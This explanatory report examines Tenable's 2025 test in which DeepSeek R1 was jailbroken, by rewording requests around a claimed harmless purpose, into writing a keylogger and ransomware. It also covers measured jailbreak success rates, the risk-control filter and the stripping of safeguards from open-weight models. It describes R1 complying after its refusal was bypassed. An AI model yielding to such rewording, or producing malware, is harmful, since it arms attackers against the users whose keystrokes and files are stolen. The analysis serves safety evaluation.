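# Tenable's 2025 tests of DeepSeek R1 on keylogger and ransomware code

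## DeepSeek R1 and how its safeguards work

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code when a user asks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025. On 13 March 2025, the security company Tenable published a test of whether R1 would write malicious software, or malware. In Tenable's *DeepSeek Deep Dive*, Nick Miles reported that the model refused at first, complied after Tenable reworded the request, and produced code that ran only after manual repair.

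The test covered two kinds of malware. A keylogger secretly records what a person types, including passwords and private messages. It is useful to an attacker only until the victim notices it, so much of the work of writing one goes into hiding the program and its record of keystrokes. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, the data needed to make the files readable again.

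A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use role-play or leading questions. Jailbreaks don't change the model itself.

The harm from a successful jailbreak depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with other available tools and information. A textbook keylogger gives little uplift to a programmer who could find the same code with a search engine, and perhaps more to someone who would not know what to search for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that tests by the company and outside security experts found GPT-4 added only "limited, incremental capabilities" to what attackers could already do with public tools that use no AI. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and GPT-4 is older than R1.

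### The model and its release

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). From that day, people could use it through the company's website or paid programming interface, or download it. R1 has open weights, meaning DeepSeek published the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so anyone can run or alter the model on their own machines. Its MIT licence also allows commercial use.

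R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. DeepSeek therefore also published six smaller "distilled" models, trained on a larger model's output. Mindplex's *Deepseek LLM released* (2025) lists their sizes as 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. IBM's *DeepSeek* warns that they are fundamentally different from R1 despite their names. Someone who runs "DeepSeek R1" on a laptop is almost certainly running a distilled model, so a test of the full model is weak evidence about what that person would get.

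R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its reasoning step by step before each answer. Users can read this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. DeepSeek trained R1 to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The method suits tasks with checkable answers, such as competition programming, where R1 outperformed 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces.

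*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the expanded version of DeepSeek's technical paper, says that the company's researchers had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering and that R1 was not a huge improvement on its predecessor in that area. R1 also could not use outside tools, so it could not compile its own code to see whether it ran, and users had to find the faults themselves.

### Two layers of protection

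DeepSeek protects R1 with trained refusals and a filter. The refusals are part of the model's weights, so downloaded copies have them too. The filter, which DeepSeek calls the risk control system, runs on the company's hosted service and doesn't come with the download.

DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse harmful requests. It assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate grading model to tell the two apart. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, this model scored R1's responses to safety-related prompts. It scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace, because harmful detail can appear there as easily as in the final answer.

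The training algorithm then turned scores into changes in the weights. R1 wrote a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compared the score of each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose R1 writes four responses to a harmful request. Two are refusals, which score 1, and two are compliant, which score 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each compliant response an advantage of −1. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

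This procedure shifts the probabilities of the model's responses rather than giving it a fixed rule. The shift is most dependable for requests that resemble those in the training data, which helps explain why unusual wording can get past a refusal. DeepSeek used general prompts and the graders' scores only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because the researchers found that longer training against such graders could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without improving its behaviour.

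R1's training led it to refuse Tenable's first request for a keylogger. Its reasoning trace mentioned the harmful uses of keyloggers, guidelines against helping with anything harmful or illegal, and the possibility that the user was studying security. The reply was polite and suggested legitimate ways to learn the subject. Tenable cautions that such a trace is pattern recognition, even if it resembles human thinking.

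The risk control system is separate from R1. After each round of conversation, it compares the user's message with a list of keywords that DeepSeek associates with ethical and safety problems, and flags the exchange as potentially unsafe if it finds a match. It then sends the user's message and R1's response to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model from December 2024, with a fixed set of instructions. V3 checks the response against eleven safety standards, writes a short analysis and lists by number the standards it violates. The system uses this result to determine whether to retract the exchange.

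Two of the eleven standards apply directly to malware. The sixth prohibits advice on cybercrime, including hacking, information theft, data tampering and online fraud. The first covers jailbreaks. Under it, V3 must watch for role-play, leading questions and similar manipulation, and must count unsafe content as a violation even if it comes with a disclaimer.

V3 checks the finished response, so even if a jailbreak works on R1, the output still has to pass a second model with a different task. The keyword list looks like the weaker part of the design because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, a request that contains none of the listed terms never reaches V3. The paper does not include the list. The filter may have worked somewhat differently during Tenable's test in March 2025, because this description was written later. The same safety report uses benchmark results that DeepSeek recorded in April.

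### The same request on a downloaded copy

Suppose a user phrases a request for a keylogger as a jailbreak. On DeepSeek's own service, R1 processes the request first. If its trained refusal holds, it writes no code. If the refusal fails, R1 writes the code, but the filter then matches a word in the request to its keyword list, V3 finds a violation of the sixth standard, and the system withdraws the answer. A downloaded copy has the same weights, and its refusal fails in the same way on the same request, but no filter follows, so the user keeps the code.

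In DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests, the filter cut the share of unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%. Tenable did not state whether it had used the hosted service or a downloaded copy, so it is unclear from its post whether the filter failed to catch the malware or was not in use.

DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 to others build a similar filter. A company with customers and a reputation may well do so, but someone who downloads R1 to write malware has no reason to, and could switch off any filter that came with the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states more generally that anyone who has a model's weights can trivially disable or bypass add-on safeguards.

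Attackers can also target R1's trained refusals through fine-tuning, which is more thorough than jailbreaking because it changes the model's weights. It involves further training on a small set of examples, and DeepSeek acknowledges that others could use it to compromise R1's built-in protections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model, so the concern is highly motivated attackers. Those attackers can use models that others have already modified, since people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards and shared the results.

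That count comes from Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, who also explain why a developer cannot correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights. They contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it kept on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way because it had published the weights. Users were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and there is no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing their copies.

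DeepSeek is in the same position with R1. It can quickly improve its filter, and it can publish a safer successor, but neither step changes the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded. Openness also has benefits. Casper and colleagues note that R1's release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

### Why security firms tested R1 so quickly

Security firms began publishing tests of R1 within days of its release. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release, Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* summarized the week's findings. Palo Alto Networks had used basic jailbreaks to get R1's help with malware and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Enkrypt AI had found R1 more prone than OpenAI's o1 to write malware and other insecure code. The firms moved quickly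 partly because of the publicity around R1, which rivalled o1 at a fraction of the investment and dominated the American press's AI coverage. They also had a record of earlier misuse to draw on.

In February 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of five state-linked groups, two connected with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia. They had mostly wanted research, translation and help with simple code, though one of the Chinese groups had looked into common ways of hiding a running program, a problem keylogger writers also face. OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) describes a case closer to Tenable's test, in which an Iran-linked group used ChatGPT to debug Android malware that could collect a phone's contacts, call logs, browsing history and location. OpenAI called the malware relatively rudimentary. A year after the first bans, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025)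 reported further cases involving North Korea-linked hackers and ordinary criminals, including romance and fake-job scammers who appeared to operate from Cambodia.

Google had seen something similar with its chatbot Gemini. Its *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), published the month R1 was released, covers government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries. They used Gemini to research targets, troubleshoot code and, in some Russian cases, rewrite publicly available malware in another programming language. A handful of users pasted in jailbreak prompts from the internet and added a request for malware or ransomware. Gemini refused, and Google found no sign that the groups were developing new capabilities. By November 2025, however, Google (2025) reported that attackers were deploying new AI-enabled malware in live operations.

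OpenAI and Google could compile these records because the conversations took place on their own services, where staff could examine requests and close accounts. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model this way. OpenAI saw one sign of this unmonitored use when it found a network of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool's code referred most often to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and the account debugging it also mentioned an unspecified DeepSeek model. OpenAI could not tell whether or where anyone had used the tool.

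Criminals had meanwhile begun to sell their own chatbots. WormGPT, which had no safeguards, appeared in 2023, and its maker told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had run from the start on GPT-J 6B, a small open model. GhostGPT followed in late 2024. Abnormal Security's *How GhostGPT Empowers Cybercriminals with Uncensored AI* (2025) describes it as probably a thin layer of software over either a jailbroken ChatGPT or an open-source model. According to Techzine, GhostGPT's sellers used Telegram, promised to keep no logs, and charged $50 for a week or $150 for a month.

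The quality of these products is less clear. Abnormal Security, which sells defences against such attacks, tested GhostGPT on a phishing email but did not report testing it on malware. The security company Sophos read through four criminal forums and found many users unimpressed. Some called the chatbots scams, and others thought language models in general were unsuitable for writing malware.

R1 gave such customers free access to a far larger model than GPT-J, without having to trust a seller or risk a ban from a provider. Tenable expected criminals to try it for that reason. The effort of writing a jailbreak or downloading a model may have been an obstacle, since GhostGPT was advertised as requiring neither, and some people were evidently willing to pay $50 a week for that convenience.

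## Tenable's keylogger and ransomware tests

Tenable asked R1 to write a small Windows keylogger in C++ and what Tenable called "a simple ransomware sample". Ideally, the keylogger would not appear in Task Manager, the Windows tool that lists running programs, and would hide or encrypt its log of recorded keystrokes.

R1 refused Tenable's direct request for a keylogger, but Tenable got around the refusal by claiming a harmless purpose. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek’s Malware-Generation Capabilities Put to Test* reported that R1 also refused to write ransomware, but Tenable described a refusal only for the keylogger. When Tenable moved on to ransomware, it was already wording its requests to avoid a refusal.

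### The keylogger

R1 planned the keylogger in its reasoning trace before writing any code. The trace began with basic questions, such as what a keylogger is, and then compared two ways of capturing keystrokes. R1 chose one despite noting that antivirus software might detect that method. The plan left most of the work of hiding the keylogger until it could record keystrokes.

After some back and forth, R1 wrote a program with four faults that kept it from working. Tenable had to repair each of them by hand:

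- R1 had invented a constant, a named value that is supposed to be built into Windows. Tenable replaced it with a real one.
- One setting had the wrong value, so the program would not have monitored the whole desktop.
- Some text was of the wrong type for the Windows functions that had to read it.
- The program logged the wrong value, a code for the kind of keyboard event instead of the key itself.

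Tenable made one more change, which it did not count as correcting an error, so that the log showed letters instead of numbers.

Two of the four faults are easier to find than the others. The invented constant and the wrongly typed text would stop the code from compiling (being turned into a program a computer can run), and the compiler would list them with their line numbers. The wrong setting and the wrong logged value cause trouble only when the program runs, and finding them takes some knowledge of how Windows handles a keyboard.

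Tenable asked R1 to correct the faults, but it couldn't correct any, perhaps partly because it had no way to compile or run the code. Tenable concluded that R1 had come within "four show-stopping errors" of a fully functional keylogger. That is a small number for someone who can find the errors, but anyone else would be left with a program that doesn't work.

The repaired keylogger ran without a visible window and recorded a test phrase. Each letter appeared twice in the log because the program recorded both the press and the release of every key. The program was still visible in Task Manager. Tenable thought this would not matter in most cases if the program had a less conspicuous name, which is plausible because few people check Task Manager often. However, Tenable did not report testing a different name or running the program on a computer with antivirus software, although R1's reasoning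 trace had included antivirus detection as a risk.

Tenable then asked R1 how to hide the log better. R1 suggested marking the file as hidden, putting it somewhere less obvious and encrypting it, and Tenable had it implement some of these ideas. The new code had one critical error, which was another invented constant. Once Tenable had replaced the constant and removed some redundant code, the log no longer appeared in the default view of Windows' file browser, and the doubled letters were gone. The light encryption changed every character in the same fixed way, which would deter a casual reader but not a security analyst.

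R1's critical errors fell from four to one, but it was probably extending code that Tenable had already repaired, with the hardest parts correct before it began. The drop therefore does not mean that R1 had become better at the task. R1 also wrote a short script to decode the log, which recovered the test phrase. This script was the only code in the post that Tenable ran without mentioning a repair, and by far the simplest.

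R1 did worse at the most difficult part of the original goal, hiding the running keylogger from Task Manager. Tenable mentioned this work only in its conclusion, where it reported that R1 had "struggled" and that the resulting code worked after "lots of manual intervention". It didn't publish the code or list the changes, so it's unclear how much of the working version was R1's.

### The ransomware

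R1 again began by planning a program, which would find documents and spreadsheets, generate a key, encrypt the files and store the key. It got the name of a standard encryption method wrong, but it anticipated difficulties such as files the program would lack permission to change and the time needed to encrypt large ones. R1 concluded that writing ransomware was a complex task with legal and ethical implications, but it wrote some after more prompting.

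Tenable's request, which it did not publish, may have specified part of the plan. In the trace, R1 referred to an instruction about where to save the key. Deciding what a program should do is part of writing it, and a beginner might not know what to ask for.

None of the ransomware samples compiled until Tenable edited them. With edits, Tenable got "a few" to work. It did not give the total number of samples, so "a few" could be most of them or a small minority. Tenable listed its repairs to the keylogger but not those to the ransomware.

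Tenable published four fragments of code for restarting the program when the computer restarts, displaying a ransom message, finding files to encrypt and generating a key. At least one is not valid C++ as printed, so the fragments seem to show R1's original code rather than the repaired programs that worked.

Tenable published much better evidence for the keylogger than for the ransomware. It released the whole repaired keylogger program, the contents of its log and the decoded text, so another programmer could check the result. It published no comparable record of a ransomware test. Readers have to take Tenable's word that some samples encrypted files, though there is no particular reason to doubt this, since encrypting files is a routine programming task and Tenable called the result simple. Tenable did not mention whether anyone could decrypt the files afterwards, which matters to a criminal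 who hopes victims will pay.

### Limits of the test's design

The test's main limit is that experts ran it. In *DeepSeek can be gently persuaded to spit out malware code*, a report for the technology news site The Register, Jones named the researchers as Miles and Satnam Narang. Tenable's profile of Miles lists a master's degree in computer engineering, employment at the company since 2011, hundreds of plugins for its Nessus vulnerability scanner and research on industrial control systems. Someone with that background can recognise an invented Windows constant and knows where to look for the real one. The test is good evidence of what R1 could do for Miles, but no beginner took part, so it doesn't show what a beginner would have produced.

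Tenable also did not report giving the same requests to another model, so its results can't show whether R1 was easier to jailbreak than its competitors or better at writing malware. CPO Magazine's *New Tenable Report Finds DeepSeek Can Be Jailbroken to Create Malware* nevertheless cited Tenable's work to support a section headed "DeepSeek guardrails lag well behind competitors". That claim may still be true, and other firms did compare models.

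Tenable later made a similar comparison itself, in a table in *What is DeepSeek?* (2025), a guide from the end of April. The table rates R1's resistance to jailbreaks as "easily bypassed", OpenAI's o1's as "hardened" and Meta's Llama 3's as "moderate". The guide describes no test behind these ratings. It also promotes a Tenable product that finds unauthorised use of DeepSeek on company networks, so the company had a commercial interest in the subject. That interest is a reason to want evidence for the ratings, but not to dismiss the keylogger result, which other people can check.

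Tenable also did not report how many conversations it had with R1, how many wordings it tried or how much code it threw away. These numbers matter because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and code the next, or good code and then bad. For this reason, *DeepSeek-R1* advises anyone evaluating the model to run several tests and average the results. DeepSeek generated 64 responses to each question in some of its benchmarks.

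Tenable's single success was enough to show that R1 can be used to produce a keylogger, but not how often it would succeed. Tenable's post is compatible with the published version being the first attempt or the best of thirty. Success on the first attempt would suggest that R1 is a fairly dependable assistant, at least for a programmer who can fix its mistakes. If the code was the best of thirty attempts, it would be much weaker evidence of that.

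Tenable originally titled the post "DeepSeek Deep Dive Part 1", but it does not appear to have published a second part that fills these gaps.

### Which R1 did Tenable test?

Tenable did not specify which version of R1 it tested, and the name covers several. In February 2025, its *Frequently Asked Questions About DeepSeek Large Language Model (LLM)* listed the full model and the six distilled models together as "DeepSeek R1 models".

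The versions differ greatly in programming ability. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the full model solved 65.9% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, while the distilled version with 7 billion parameters solved 37.6%. Four serious errors in a short program would be less surprising from the small model than from the full one. If Tenable used a distilled version, its test may understate what the full R1 could do.

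It's also unclear where the model was running, which determines whether DeepSeek's risk control system could have intervened. The two news reports that appear to settle this are not very convincing.

*Tenable Finds DeepSeek AI Can Be Manipulated to Generate Malware*, an article by a staff writer at the Philippine newspaper Daily Guardian, described R1 as "locally hosted", meaning that it runs on the user's own machine. The article gives no source for this. The phrase may come from the introduction to Tenable's post, which refers to "DeepSeek's local LLMs", but there Tenable was describing models that anyone can download, not how it had set up its own test.

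DeepSeek's website displays R1's reasoning, as a screenshot in Tenable's February FAQ shows, so Tenable could have read it with or without a local model. CPO Magazine nonetheless suggested that a local model had given the researchers a unique opportunity to study it. Jones's report for The Register, otherwise one of the more detailed accounts, does not mention how the model was hosted.

The transcripts in Tenable's post contain one indirect clue to how Tenable accessed R1. The model's reasoning sits between a pair of text markers that separate it from the final answer. The downloadable model includes these markers in its output, whereas DeepSeek's paid programming interface returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields. The markers are weak evidence that Tenable used a downloaded copy or one on another company's servers, because Tenable could easily have added them to make the transcripts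 clearer.

A downloaded copy seems somewhat more likely than DeepSeek's own service, but the question remains open.

### From the post to the headlines

In its post, Tenable concluded that R1 could produce "the basic structure for malware", but that the more advanced features required further prompting and manual editing. A Tenable newsletter similarly called R1 a useful starting point that "requires additional prompting and debugging". At the end of the post, Tenable predicted that R1 would probably encourage criminals to develop more malicious code with AI.

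The press release, which KBI.Media published as *Tenable Research Finds That DeepSeek R1 Can Be Tricked Into Developing Malware*, goes further and claims that R1 makes exploring malware development easier for people with "little to no coding experience". It also acknowledges that R1's output needed manual refinement.

Tenable's post said that R1's collection of techniques and search terms could help someone with "no prior experience in writing malicious code" learn the relevant concepts quickly. That group includes experienced programmers who have never written malware, and they could probably have fixed the keylogger's four errors. The press release instead applied the finding to people with little or no coding experience, who probably could not have fixed the errors, and R1 had already failed to fix them itself.

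Its wording was qualified, since people can "explore" a subject without producing anything that works. SecurityBrief New Zealand soon dropped that qualification, telling its readers that R1 reduces the barriers for people with minimal coding skills "to develop malware".

Most of the headlines made stronger claims than the articles beneath them. Security Magazine's *DeepSeek can develop malware, cyber experts are sharing the risks* and SC Media's *Researchers use jailbreak to build functional malware via DeepSeek* both report the repairs in the text but not in the headline. SC Media's headline is defensible because it attributes the malware to the researchers, but "functional" describes the programs after Tenable had edited them. SecurityWeek's more neutral headline fits the test better, as does Jones's opening sentence that R1 can produce working code as long as "a techie is on hand" to adjust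 it.

Some articles contain clear mistakes. CPO Magazine reported that R1 was one fatal error away from hiding the keylogger itself. According to Tenable, the single error was in the code that hid the log file, and hiding the program took far more work. SecureWorld's *DeepSeek and AI-Generated Malware Pose New Danger for Cybersecurity* (2025) attributes two quotations to Tenable's report, including one calling R1's semi-functional code a wake-up call for the industry. Neither quotation appears in the current version of Tenable's post.

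Information Security Buzz gave a detailed and largely accurate account of the keylogger, but also claimed that criminals no longer need expensive custom models such as WormGPT. Tenable had expected criminals to try R1, but it did not compare R1 with WormGPT or any other chatbot made for criminals.

The amount of coverage also makes the result look better supported than it is, because all of these articles are based on the same few conversations between Tenable's researchers and R1. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, commented on the test in at least five of the publications, often in identical words. J Stephen Kowski of the email security company SlashNext gave the same advice in four of them. Both men offered opinions on Tenable's findings but didn't describe repeating the test.

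The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the test in its public database of harm from AI. It collects news reports there and sorts them into incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The entry, *DeepSeek AI Vulnerability Enables Malware Code Generation*, contradicts itself. Its summary refers to a potential risk and "an AI security hazard", but the explanation below classifies the event as an incident, on the grounds that R1's use "has directly led to harm through facilitating malware creation".

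Tenable's researchers did not attack anyone in the test. They recorded their own typing and did not report giving the ransomware to anyone else or using it on anyone's files, so by the monitor's own distinction the test was a hazard rather than an incident. The entry labels both passages as AI-generated, and the page carries a notice that its contents should not be treated as the official views of the OECD or its members. Even so, an estimate of the harm AI has caused that is based on the monitor's incident count would include this demonstration.

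## Measured tests of DeepSeek's resistance to jailbreaks

Tenable's single success does not show how often R1's refusals fail. Other testers measured this by sending R1 dozens or thousands of harmful requests. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak gets a compliant answer.

Without DeepSeek's filter, attacks on R1 succeeded roughly 80% of the time or more in several tests. It is harder to judge whether R1 was unusually weak, because its competitors' scores vary widely between tests and some testers compared R1 without a filter to models that had one.

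### Fifty out of fifty

The best-known result came from researchers at the networking company Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, in January 2025. They used HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. Cisco picked 50 requests at random and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. The program found jailbreaks that worked on R1 for all 50, and the assessment cost less than $50.

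The same program succeeded on 26% of the requests to OpenAI's o1-preview. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives success rates from 36% to 96% for the other four models, with Meta's Llama 3.1 the highest.

A perfect score on 50 requests doesn't mean that R1 would comply with every harmful request. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in a row is p multiplied by itself 50 times. For a true rate of 94.2%:

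0.942^50 ≈ 0.05

Cisco's result is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 94%. If a model resisted about 6% of attacks, every attack would still succeed in one such test out of twenty.

The difference between R1 and Llama 3.1 is also too small to mean much. Attacks succeeded on Llama for 48 of the 50 requests (96%), two fewer than on R1. If the models were equally easy to jailbreak and chance decided which one withstood each of those two attacks, there would be a 50% chance that the same model withstood both. Some commenters on Cisco's post noticed that Llama and GPT-4o had done little better than R1. The gap between R1 and o1-preview, 37 requests out of 50, is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

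Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but reported no experiment to test this. Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly, so a model can evidently fail without R1's kind of training.

Cisco counted a jailbreak as successful if R1 gave an affirmative answer, so the keylogger R1 wrote in Tenable's test would have counted as a success before anyone fixed the code. Cisco used software to detect refusals and people to verify the jailbreaks, but did not report the quality of the answers.

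Cisco also had a commercial interest in the results. Its post recommends that companies buy third-party safeguards and mentions Cisco's own product, AI Defense. This is a reason to discount the post's more alarming language, but less of a reason to doubt the gap between R1 and o1-preview, since Cisco would benefit from bad results for any model.

*Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model*, by AppSOC, another company that sells AI security software, gives R1 a "failure rate" of 93% for malware generation and 91% for jailbreaking, and an overall risk score of 8.3 out of 10. These numbers are hard to interpret because AppSOC did not explain what counted as a failure, report whether any of the malware ran, or give scores for another model. Part of the overall score reflects compliance risk, which AppSOC rated higher because R1's publisher is Chinese.

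The published figures are also inconsistent. ITPro Today reported a malware failure rate of 98.8% from 6,400 tests and a lowest failure rate in any category of 19.2%, but the lowest on AppSOC's own page is 68%. In a separate summary, AppSOC cautioned that it had tested "a version" of R1 and that other versions might behave differently. The score is some evidence that R1 would readily attempt to write malware, but it adds little to what Tenable's test showed about the quality of the code.

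### Bare weights and filtered services

DeepSeek's own safety tests are larger and more informative. Its researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection, and in a sample its judgments agreed with people's more than 95% of the time.

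| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with risk control system | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control system | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Jailbreaks more than tripled the share of unsafe answers from R1 on its own, but halved it when the risk control system was in place. The filtered service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak requests but only 27.3% of the direct questions, probably because the wording of a jailbreak tends to trigger the filter even as it weakens the model's refusal.

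DeepSeek noted that other companies' results include whatever external filters those companies use. R1's 85.9% was measured without its filter, so comparing it with o1's 12.1% is a misleading way to judge how well DeepSeek trained its model. With its filter, R1's figure is 4.3%, which is better than those for o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

However, an attacker can avoid R1's filter by downloading the model, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with o1. Comparing unfiltered R1 with filtered o1 is lopsided, but it is relevant because someone deciding which model to misuse would be choosing between those two.

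To judge R1's trained refusals fairly, we need to compare it with other models without filters, and DeepSeek's table contains at least one. DeepSeek's V3, which has the same base model as R1, gave unsafe answers to only 36.4% of the jailbreak requests without the filter. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which DeepSeek groups with models that lack a filter when people run them locally, scored 29.7%. The missing filter therefore explains only part of R1's result, and R1's refusals on this test were much weaker than those of similar models.

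In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in R1 but a different ranking. They tested the full R1 with 3,100 questions based on China's security requirements for AI services. The Chinese team included researchers from Beihang University and the security company 360, who had no obvious reason to favour American models.

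On direct questions, R1 gave unsafe answers more often than V3 in every category the team scored. Jailbreaks typically succeeded against R1 80% to 95% of the time, close to DeepSeek's figure. V3 did worse, with success rates of 95% to 100% in many categories. Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 1.9%, but Tencent offers it as a hosted service, and a filter may have lowered that rate.

Both studies found that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but they reached different conclusions about whether V3 was any better. This is most likely because they used different jailbreaks, since a model can resist one kind and fail against another. Ying and colleagues also asked mainly about political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights, so their results are only indirect evidence about malware.

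R1 without its filter scored 35% for safety on HarmBench, the collection Cisco used, compared with 84% for o1 and 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek offered a partial defence, attributing the low score to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 wrote out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when it should have refused.

This is a reasonable objection to using HarmBench to measure danger, because reproducing song lyrics doesn't make a model more useful to a criminal. Some of Cisco's 50 successes may have involved copyrighted text, but DeepSeek did not publish a score without the copyright questions, so the size of the effect is unknown. Copyright also can't explain the 85.9% in DeepSeek's own test, where intellectual property was a small part of the material.

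The HarmBench results suggest another cause. When DeepSeek judged only R1's final answers, not its reasoning traces, the safety score without the filter rose from 35% to 58%. In the additional cases that passed, R1 had apparently put harmful material in its reasoning and then given an acceptable answer. OpenAI does not show users o1's full reasoning, so any similar lapses there would be hidden.

DeepSeek's results for illegal activity, a category that includes cybercrime, are closer to Tenable's subject. Without a jailbreak or a filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of these questions, compared with 22.5% for GPT-4o, 14.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.3% for o1. With the filter used in DeepSeek's service, R1's rate was 6.6%. DeepSeek's description of R1 as performing exceptionally well in this category fits the filtered service but not the downloadable model.

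DeepSeek was assessing its own product. It had no incentive to exaggerate the 85.9% figure, which is among the most damaging published about R1. The 4.3% figure deserves more caution because DeepSeek designed the filter, the questions and the collection of jailbreaks. A fixed collection also can't show how well the filter would work against someone who kept changing approach after each rejection.

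### The US government's comparison

The American government published its own comparison in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models were the original R1, its May 2025 update, R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

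NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Most of the American models were newer than R1-0528, but age may not explain the gap, since NIST described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models even though V3.1 was newer still.

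How CAISI ran the models matters more. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services. This can be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but is unlikely to be true of the other three, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. The headline results therefore probably compared unfiltered DeepSeek models with American models, most of which ran on their developers' systems.

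Ticong gave compliance rates of 5% to 12% for the American models and 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's. If the American range includes gpt-oss, which has open weights, then that model complied with at most 12% of the requests, and open weights alone can't explain DeepSeek's results. The ranges are best treated as approximate, because NIST reported 94% for R1-0528, just below DeepSeek's range.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Hijacking mainly endangers people who use DeepSeek's models, and the results are weak evidence of how readily the models help someone write malware.

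The government did not present these results neutrally. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency under that kind of pressure might choose tests that favor its own country's companies.

Even so, the figure for R1-0528 is credible. DeepSeek and a largely Chinese team had already found that jailbreaks usually worked on the original R1, and neither had a reason to help American companies. The national interest is more of a reason to be careful with the 8% figure for American models, because that figure depends on which models CAISI chose and how it ran them.

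### Newer models

Later tests suggest that DeepSeek's weakness to jailbreaks outlasted R1. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model blocked every direct harmful request but that jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

Another Chinese company's open-weight model has resisted jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI tested it with 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The testers tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of the requests even when jailbroken this way. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

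CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without an added filter, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on. GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals to protect it, so the result is further evidence that a company can publish a model's weights and still train it to resist ordinary jailbreaks. The result also makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's earlier findings as simple hostility to Chinese models.

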